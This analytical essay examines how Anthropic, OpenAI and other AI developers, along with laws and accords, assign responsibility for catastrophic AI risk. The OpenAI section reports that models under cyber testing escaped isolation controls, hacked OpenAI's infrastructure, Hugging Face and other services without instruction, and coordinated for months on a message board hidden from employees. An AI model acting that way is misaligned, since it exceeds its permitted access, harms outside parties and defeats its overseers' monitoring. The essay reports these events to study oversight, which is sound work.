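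The argument about competitors is plausible, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, because it would justify almost any release as long as a rival seemed worse. Anthropic partly recognises this, since the board and the Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on such a comparison. This requirement is probably the policy's most valuable limit on the officer and the chief executive, although they presumably have a large say in whether a report relies on the comparison heavily enough to need approval.

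Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for the Centre for the Governance of AI, were fairly negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses internally before releasing them. But they worried that the company would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding the same transparency. They thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes no company can solve the problem alone.

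Their main complaint about accountability is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest requiring board approval before the company deploys any model above a certain capability level. This would address the weakness of the officer's position, because a disagreement with the chief executive would reach the directors before release instead of after.

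The policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out information that matters to the assessment. Until November, the people whose work the reviewers would examine could avoid this requirement by concluding that no model had crossed the threshold. Now that Anthropic has declared the threshold met, its next heavily redacted report should trigger the requirement. Even then, the reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and the officer and the chief executive will already have approved it.

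## OpenAI's head of preparedness

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023, but OpenAI has switched between naming one person to lead its work on catastrophic risk and spreading that work across teams. Three people served as head of preparedness between October 2023 and July 2026, and the post was empty for about a third of that time. These changes are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison at an AI company. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems while the post was filled, and OpenAI paused some of its training soon after it reportedly split up the preparedness team. Neither event is good evidence for or against putting one person in charge.

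### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team shortly before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was its first head, and the team's work included evaluating the most advanced models and trying to make them misbehave, according to The Decoder. That December the company published its first Preparedness Framework, a 27-page document for rating each model's dangers on a scorecard. "We really need to have science," Mądry said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

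The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is meant to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to such harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it opens up a new kind of route, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. Until the company has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model, it must "halt further development".

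Several groups have a say in each release. Staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more study. If it has crossed one, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group judges whether they are sufficient. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

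The framework does not mention a head of preparedness, only a "safety organization leader" who helps the advisory group oversee the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet new legal requirements, mentions the post only in a list of people and groups who may propose changes to that document. The head of preparedness ran the team that gathered much of the evidence, but therefore had no formal power to stop a release. Anthropic's officer, by contrast, must approve risk reports alongside the chief executive.

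The advisory group cannot stop a release either. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, usually for a year at a time, and can make decisions without it. The framework says the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't delay an urgent safety measure or a launch that worries it. Members who want another term also have some reason to avoid opposing leadership.

Only the board can overrule the chief executive. When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman and Mądry were members, which gave the head of preparedness direct access to directors. Mądry lost the preparedness post two months later. In September, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a board member and computer scientist, would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer on it. This made the committee more independent of the chief executive, but the framework does not guarantee the head of preparedness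 a seat on the committee or a private meeting with it.

### Three heads in 33 months

| Period | Head of preparedness | Approximate length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | 9 months | OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 8 months | He joined a healthcare team as an intern |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody | 10 to 11 months | OpenAI advertised the post in December |
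| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | 5 months | He moved to work on self-improving AI |

The three heads held the job for a little over seven months on average. OpenAI told staff that Mądry would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but someone who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power, which would mean that his successor took over the job without his influence.

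Candela announced in April 2025 that he had left the post three weeks earlier. By then, OpenAI had split preparedness work among teams responsible for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. A spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under the advisory group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and that she was deciding which safeguards were necessary. The vacancy was less alarming than the one at Silicon Valley Bank because OpenAI had at least said who was overseeing the work.

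In December OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports Altman's warning that it would be "a stressful job". OpenAI may have decided that spreading the work had been a mistake, or more capable models may have created more work. The article names Mądry as the previous head and leaves out Candela. The mistake is understandable because OpenAI announced neither man's departure publicly, but an employee who wants to raise a warning also needs to know who holds the post.

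Short tenures make it difficult to hold anyone responsible. A head who leaves after seven months may be gone before a bad decision causes harm. British regulators could fine TSB's former information chief five years after a failed computer migration because the bank had recorded his duties in writing. OpenAI has published no comparable record of its head of preparedness's duties. Each new head must also learn what the company has promised before they can object to a broken promise. One former employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised" because safety procedures were so siloed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the 2025 framework quietly dropped an earlier promise to test models specially trained for risky subjects such as bioengineering.

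Turnover at OpenAI is also high outside safety. Twelve executives had left in 2026 by August, and the chief revenue officer announced her departure after eight months. The company may therefore have treated its safety leaders no worse than its other executives. But unlike a new head of sales, who can check last quarter's figures, a new head of preparedness cannot easily tell whether a quarter passed without incident because the company was safe or because it was lucky.

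### The reorganisation of July 2026

On 10 July news broke that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. The company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

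Heidecke's duties had included testing for dangerous capabilities, which overlapped with Scandinaro's work. So even before the reorganisation, it may not have been clear which of them was responsible for a given problem.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report. An OpenAI spokesperson then told TNW on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety".

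In both accounts, different people lead the work on different subjects. OpenAI has not disputed that Scandinaro moved to a narrower job studying the implications of self-improving AI, or that other teams absorbed some of the work. The accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists. It could be a group of specialists working together under Jain, or only a label for people in separate teams. OpenAI did not name a new head of preparedness in its statement, and the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article.

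If all the subject leads report to Jain, OpenAI has arguably replaced a specialised executive with a busier one. Heidecke's old job also covered making models behave as intended and designing some of the rewards used to train them. Someone with all those duties may have little time for rare catastrophes, much as El Faro's designated person had little time to follow a storm. Jain's teams also report to a leader responsible for research, so a warning about a research project may have to go through the person responsible for the project's success.

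OpenAI's three subject leads match the framework's three main risk areas. This division is sensible, but some dangers will not fit within any one area. The framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills that can also work alone for long periods could get past OpenAI's safeguards, undermining its ability to track every other risk. It lists working alone and undermining safeguards as subjects for further research, and OpenAI's statement mentioned no leader for either. Jain could bring the specialists together, but only if she hears enough from each to see how the risks connect.

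### The Hugging Face breakout

OpenAI's models had already combined hacking with evading controls in July, while Scandinaro was still head of preparedness. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models were running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests so that staff could measure their full abilities. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, though nobody had told them to target it.

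*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI staff told a security conference on 5 August that its AI agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. The company later said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded that keeping track of what agents do is a basic part of monitoring them.

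Having a head of preparedness did not prevent the breakout. But it is hard to know whether the post made employees less careful, because nobody has published how many warnings they raised before or after Scandinaro arrived. The hidden message board points to a different problem, which is that even vigilant employees could not report activity that their monitoring did not show them.

The tests were part of the danger. Under the framework, staff are supposed to test versions of a model that rarely refuse dangerous requests and to give them the best available tools, because a weaker test could miss what an attacker might achieve. It is unclear which team ran the tests that led to the breakout. If it was Preparedness, the team that measures the danger also needed someone else to check that its experiments were safe.

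OpenAI does not appear to have made a scapegoat of its head of preparedness. Scandinaro stayed at the company, and nobody seems to have publicly blamed him. Heidecke left in the same month, but Stan's article links his departure to the reorganisation, not to the breakout. No executive seems to have publicly accepted personal responsibility, either. OpenAI had not released its full technical explanation by 18 August, and published a longer account on 26 August, according to its *Security* news page.

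### The August pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it might have a more dangerous model, the unreleased Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. After a few days of test results and expert assessments, it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A model with such capabilities could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

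News reports often described Astra as having reached the Critical threshold, but OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) calls the evaluations preliminary. This may make little practical difference, because the company says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. On 18 August it revealed that it had paused some training for two weeks. It also said that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold. Smaller training runs and product work continued. According to Forlini, this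 was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

The pause was narrower than the framework's instruction to halt development seems to require. OpenAI could argue that the instruction applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that the new security requirements were those safeguards. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided when it had complied. An independent owner would be most useful here, because somebody needs to ask whether the new requirements are adequate or merely what the company could put in place quickly.

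OpenAI has not said who decided on the pause, as TNW points out. The announcement of 7 August uses "we" throughout and lists only OpenAI as its author. Under the framework, the advisory group should have assessed Astra and made a recommendation, and Altman or his delegate should have made the final decision. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the pause to reporters, but this does not show he ordered it.

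The cause of the pause is also uncertain. If the pause lasted a full two weeks and had ended by 18 August, it began by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The company may have rounded up the length of the pause, or it may already have stopped some work because of the Hugging Face breakout. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it also said the incident had made them more urgent.

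One of the new rules does not depend on a single owner. Automated monitors must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test, so nobody has to argue for stopping, as with Boeing's new factory rule.

The rule creates a new weakness if any one team can dismiss an alert. If each of the three teams wrongly dismissed 5% of real alerts, independently of the others, about 14% of them would be dismissed by at least one team. Requiring all three to agree would make such mistakes very rare, but would also cause more unnecessary pauses. OpenAI expects the new controls as a whole to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, so someone will probably propose relaxing them. It could help to have a clear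 owner who must approve any such change and give reasons.

### Why the sequence settles little

The breakout came before the split and the pause came after it, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI did better without a head of preparedness. The old team may have contributed a lot to the pause, because OpenAI judged Astra against thresholds it had published in 2025 and probably used tests that Preparedness staff had developed. The breakout may have resulted from decisions made while the post was vacant, since the agents had cooperated for months and Scandinaro had arrived only in February.

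After a public scandal like the breakout, almost any company would be more careful with its next powerful hacking model. Suppose a company that spread responsibility would have paused 95% of the time, and one with a named owner 85% of the time. Someone who started out undecided between these figures and the reverse would be only about 53% confident in the likelier option after seeing the pause. New leaders, closer attention from politicians and preparations to go public could also have affected the decision.

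Earlier events are also inconclusive, because OpenAI was sometimes careful and sometimes careless both with and without a head of preparedness. While Candela held the role, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its safety report. Soon after he left, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. But in June 2025, still without a head of preparedness, the company announced extra safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

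A fairer comparison would cover every release since 2023 and measure how long warnings took to reach a decision-maker and how often they changed the outcome. OpenAI may already have some of this data, because the framework requires it to document the reports its advisory group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. An outside researcher with access to these records could learn more from routine decisions than from two dramatic ones, but would still have to account for the models becoming more dangerous over the same period.

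### Specialists beside engineers, or a separate team

The best argument for splitting up the work is that specialists who sit with engineers can find problems early enough to change the design. A biologist on the team that trains a model may hear about a new ability weeks before a central team tests it. TNW also notes that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. Engineers may find it harder to treat biological risk as somebody else's job when the person responsible sits beside them. The Astra decision is consistent with this argument, since OpenAI made a public announcement within days of its first worrying results.

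Supporters of a separate team worry that specialists could face pressure over unwelcome findings. A manager who needs to finish the model may also influence the specialist's pay and promotion, as happened to some Boeing engineers who did work for the regulator. A separate team can present its evidence to the company's leaders without first persuading the people whose work it criticises. It also gives employees, regulators and reporters someone to question afterwards. TNW reported that OpenAI had not identified the senior staff who took over the work.

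OpenAI's history gives critics reason to be suspicious. In 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than humans, and later dissolved a team that studied whether the world was ready for such systems. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment before leaving, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of shiny products. Leike has strong views about OpenAI and later joined its rival Anthropic, but he saw firsthand how the company treated a separate safety team. His experience can support either side, since Superalignment was separate and still reportedly did not get the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

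OpenAI could keep the specialists with the engineers while protecting the specialists' independence. For example, someone outside the product and research teams could set their pay, and each specialist could have the right to take a disagreement directly to the board's safety committee. The company could also name the specialists and publish what each is responsible for. None of this would require a single head of preparedness, though one would still be useful for risks that span more than one specialist's area.

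Wider access to information would help under either arrangement. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. Anthropic sends its full risk reports to at least 200 employees without being asked. An OpenAI engineer who assumes the specialists are handling the risks will probably never request the summary, so the people most affected by crowding out are the least likely to see evidence that might worry them.

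### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and wrote an essay for The Atlantic about the company's approach to risk. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he argued OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that its inevitable mistakes are becoming more serious as AI becomes more capable. His examples included the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices.

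If Robinson is right, a new head of preparedness will not help much unless OpenAI also changes when it allows an experiment to begin. Careful employees can still cause a disaster if their usual method is to try something and fix what goes wrong. His essay is one person's judgement, and people who resign in protest tend to be more critical than those who stay. But his old job was to explain OpenAI's safety work to outsiders, so he probably knew more than most employees about how that work differed from what the company published.

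OpenAI had already accepted part of this argument. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run can continue. Ideally these would become safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledged that it would struggle to make them as rigorous as in those industries, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

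A safety case would move the decision to an earlier stage, when stopping is cheaper and fewer people have an interest in carrying on. But someone must still read it and be willing to reject it. If the research leaders who want the training run also approve its safety case, the document could become another signed assurance like the one TSB's board accepted. Outside experts could be more sceptical, and OpenAI promised in August to let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra. But OpenAI's framework mostly lets the company decide when a model needs outside testing, so the people who most need an independent opinion can choose not to ask for one.

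## What AI laws and agreements require, and how other AI companies assign responsibility

Anthropic and OpenAI largely chose their own arrangements, because no American or European AI law requires a company to put one executive in charge of catastrophic risk. New York came close in December 2025, when its governor signed a law that made AI developers designate senior staff to ensure compliance, but a rewrite three months later removed the requirement. California's law and a White House agreement call for governance structures instead of a named person in charge. The European Union's voluntary code goes furthest by encouraging companies to have a risk executive who does not also run research.

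### New York's lost requirement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train the most expensive AI models. It required them to adopt a safety protocol before deploying such a model. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance" (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025).

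This duty was modest, because the company could have designated any number of executives and the Act gave them no power to stop a release. They would have been responsible for compliance with the Act, which is narrower than responsibility for the risk itself. But the Act also banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so compliance would have included the most important decision, whether to deploy a model. The company would have paid any fines, which could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

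The public might never have learned the names, because a company could redact its published protocol to protect employees' privacy. But the attorney general could have demanded a much fuller copy, so after a failure the state would have known whom to question, as British regulators did at TSB.

On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the protocol with a published "frontier AI framework", required only of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the framework to describe how the company handles "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". Either a chief risk officer or a committee would satisfy that requirement.

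The one remaining duty to name people is clerical. Each large developer must give the state three contacts to receive official inquiries. These contacts don't need to be senior or know anything about safety, and the state leaves their details off its public list.

Hochul's stated reason for the rewrite does not explain why the designation was removed. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The quoted passage does not mention senior personnel, and "internal governance practices" is hardly more specific than a requirement to designate them.

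City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) suggests a likelier explanation. Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with California's law, almost word for word, and that law contained no such duty. The bill's sponsors won back a short deadline for reporting incidents but lost the ban on releasing unsafe models. The article does not mention the designation among their losses. It probably disappeared with the rest of the old text, so nobody had to argue that naming a person would do harm.

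*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions, says the designation was removed, along with an annual outside audit and whistleblower protections. The bill that AGORA reproduces contains neither the audit nor the whistleblower protections, so they probably come from an earlier draft.

Going by the dates alone, the duty to designate someone was in force for about a week. The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after the governor signed it on 19 December, and the amendment postponed the new version to 1 January 2027. Companies knew the rewrite was coming, so they had little reason to appoint anyone in the meantime.

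### What New York's law may still do for escalation

The amended Act could make a company's promises about a risk owner binding. A large developer must comply with its framework or face a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a framework required a particular officer to approve every release, the company could break the law by releasing a model while the post was empty. A company that promises only suitable governance avoids this risk, so lawyers will probably advise companies to promise less.

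The deadline for reporting incidents may do more to get warnings to executives. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Hochul had proposed 15 days, and only for confirmed incidents. The Act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If an engineer's knowledge counts, a company where warnings take four days to reach an executive will miss the deadline. Companies therefore have a good reason to give engineers a fast route to someone who can decide.

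But the deadline covers few events. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or enormous damage. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The many smaller warnings that a good risk owner would want to hear about don't trigger the deadline. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to make sure staff can tell a technical bug from a reportable incident. This is sensible, but it could also encourage staff to consider only whether an incident is reportable.

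New York could still bring back some kind of designation through the Department of Financial Services, which will enforce much of the Act and can write rules to implement it. The department already requires banks' security chiefs and chief executives to both sign a cybersecurity certificate, but it is uncertain whether its powers extend to requiring a designation. DWT warns that the federal government may try to override both New York's law and California's.

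### Whom California's law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has the same wording on governance as New York's amended Act. Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers* lists "internal governance practices" among the topics each framework must cover. The company chooses the practices and does not have to name anyone.

SB 53 does more to protect the people who raise warnings. It bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These developers must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, though they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Anthropic's policy involves a board member in complaints about its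 Responsible Scaling Officer but does not explicitly keep those complaints from the officer.

The weakness is that SB 53 limits these protections to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to find a serious problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. If naming a risk owner makes other people less watchful, those people need the special protection more, because the employees it covers are already paid to notice problems. A company would be wise to open its reporting channel to everyone, which it is free to do.

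### The European code's independent risk executive

The European Union published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter covers the most capable models and divides responsibility for their risks into four parts. A committee of the board, or a similar independent body, oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Another person, such as the head of internal audit, provides assurance that the whole system works, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

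This is the three lines model with the board's role specified, and it is close to what Schuett proposed in 2022. The code does not strictly require a company to appoint a chief risk officer, because the company can allocate the four responsibilities in another way. But a company that follows the suggested pattern can presume that it has met this part of the code, which is a strong incentive to adopt that pattern.

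Under that pattern, the executive who monitors a risk must not also be responsible for the business activities that produce it. Jared Kaplan would not qualify if he were still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because he is also its chief science officer. Anthropic could treat him as an owner of the risk and assign the monitoring to somebody outside research, or argue that its own arrangement works equally well. The first option would answer the main objection to his dual role while keeping a senior scientist involved in the decision.

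Under the code, companies should also promote a healthy risk culture among the rest of their staff. Suggested signs include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. A company that ran the same survey before and after appointing a risk owner would have some of the first direct evidence on crowding out, but no signatory appears to have published such a survey.

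### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord calls for four layers of protection from companies but does not appear to call for a named executive.

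*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the layers. Companies should first have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should then check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

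Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, differs from Mascellino in describing the second layer as a dedicated team that manages the controls. A team that both runs the controls and reports on them is assessing its own work, as El Faro's designated person did. Mascellino's version separates the two jobs and is probably closer to the accord's intent, since the board committee is supposed to hear from both the people running the controls and the auditors.

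The committee's duty to see that problems get fixed is the most promising part. Boeing's board had a safety committee for years while the company failed to fix its instructions for removing parts, so receiving reports is not enough. An independent committee has less influence where one person controls the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and could replace directors who opposed him.

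Under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", but it doesn't specify which person inside the company is responsible. The lack of an identifiable responsible person also helped defeat the prosecution after the Herald of Free Enterprise sank.

The accord also creates no legal requirements, so a company that never hired the outside auditor would risk only embarrassment if somebody noticed. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters it was "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. Basu (2026) gives a blunter summary of the terms, which includes "police yourselves", in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns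 day of accelerating ambition*.

Deutscher points out that the companies that signed the accord already had several of these practices. The practices had not always worked. For example, OpenAI had controls meant to isolate the models that broke into Hugging Face. For the accord to change much, the new auditors would have to find weaknesses in such controls before models exploit them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

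The safety frameworks that four other large developers published in 2025 show how differently companies assign responsibility when the choice is theirs.

| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Does the framework name a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Research and safety teams | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | No |
| Meta | Internal experts, with outside ones where appropriate | A team of senior leaders | No |
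| Microsoft | Staff who test the model and recommend whether to deploy it | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | No, only the role |
| xAI | Risk owners for separate areas, such as weapons and loss of control | Unclear | No, only the role |

Google DeepMind relies most heavily on shared decisions. Unlike the players in the volunteer's dilemma, members of a council can talk to one another, so they are better placed to make sure someone acts. But an outsider cannot tell who argued for a release, and after a bad decision each member can blame the others. Parliament changed the law because British bankers used this excuse so often.

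Microsoft comes closer to making executives responsible for the result, since they must approve a recommendation that includes the case for deploying the model. The words "or their delegates" weaken this, because the person who approves it may be several levels below the executive. Microsoft's ordinary internal audit and board oversight also cover the framework, which suits a large company with an established audit department.

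On paper, xAI's arrangement is the closest to having a designated owner, though it assigns one person to each kind of danger instead of one to all of them. It resembles OpenAI's division of the work after July 2026 and has the same weakness with dangers that span more than one person's area. xAI's record also shows that a plan to name owners guarantees little. It published a draft proposing them in February 2025, but that July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report, and did not publish one until August.

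### What experts wanted in 2023

Appointing a single risk executive was already a familiar proposal by then. In 2023, Schuett and six colleagues asked experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 responded to a list of 50 possible practices. The list included having a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team.

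The most popular practices concerned testing and outside scrutiny. For example, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it, test it for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit it. The results are a useful record of what well-informed people favoured, but the researchers chose whom to invite. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing that a company should have a chief risk officer, and the researchers did not ask whether appointing one might make colleagues less careful.

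Companies have since adopted testing much more readily than they have appointed risk officers. Anthropic created its Responsible Scaling Officer role later that year, but most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 had no such role. Some of this reluctance may be reasonable, given the mixed evidence from banks. But testing also leaves a company in control of its decisions, which a strong risk officer might not.

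### Should executives be personally liable?

The fines in New York and California are small for the companies they cover. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. People who favour personal liability argue that executives will take a risk more seriously if they could be penalised personally.

American food and drug law offers a model called the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The Supreme Court decided the leading case, *United States v. Park*, in 1975. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. They wrote to Park, but when they later reinspected the Baltimore warehouse, they found rodents again. Park said he had asked about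 the problem and relied on subordinates he trusted to deal with it.

A jury convicted him anyway, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he had intended harm or knew of each violation. The Court also let them use the earlier trouble in Philadelphia to show that he had reason to doubt the people he relied on. He was fined $250, but later defendants have gone to prison, including two egg company executives who received three months each after a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

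The doctrine would discourage the reliance involved in crowding out, because a chief executive could not escape liability just by appointing a head of safety. It would also tie blame to power, because an officer can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation. A risk owner with no stop authority would therefore have a defence, and prosecutors would have to look higher up. None of the AI rules described here has anything similar.

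It is harder to tell whether the doctrine changes conduct, because prosecutions under it are too rare to study statistically. A 2016 research review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found little evidence that punishment alone deters corporate crime. Combining penalties with inspections and other measures seemed to work better.

The best evidence in favour comes from nineteenth-century banking. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied banks in New England, where managers could lose their own money if a bank failed. New marital property laws then protected the wealth of managers' wives, but only for couples who married after the laws changed. In their 2021 paper, they found that banks whose managers married after the change took on more debt relative to their capital and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Executives seem to take fewer risks when they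 have more to lose. But those managers faced fairly predictable financial losses, which are different from a small chance of prosecution over an unprecedented accident.

The main objection is that liability discourages disclosure. Suppose an executive discovers a violation that carries a personal penalty P. Hiding it adds a further penalty C, but only if somebody finds out, which happens with probability d. An executive who cares only about avoiding punishment will report the violation if:

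P < d × (P + C)

If one hidden violation in five comes to light, reporting carries the lower expected penalty only when C, the added penalty for concealment, is more than four times P, the penalty for the violation itself. Halving P for anyone who reports promptly lowers that threshold to one and a half times P. Executives also care about their reputations and about the people they might hurt, so many will report even when the penalties alone favor concealment. Joe Sullivan's conviction for the Uber cover-up at least raises the C that executives can expect.

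Danish air traffic control offers some evidence that people report more incidents when they are protected from punishment. A 2001 law made controllers' incident reports confidential and largely protected those who filed them from penalties. According to the air traffic service, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The service also introduced a new reporting system and encouraged staff to use it, so the increase cannot be attributed to the law alone.

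An AI law could try to encourage both prevention and prompt reporting by making executives liable for dangers they had the power to fix, while reducing the penalty for those who report within New York's 72-hour deadline. Lawmakers would still have to decide how to treat an executive who promptly reports a disaster they should have prevented.
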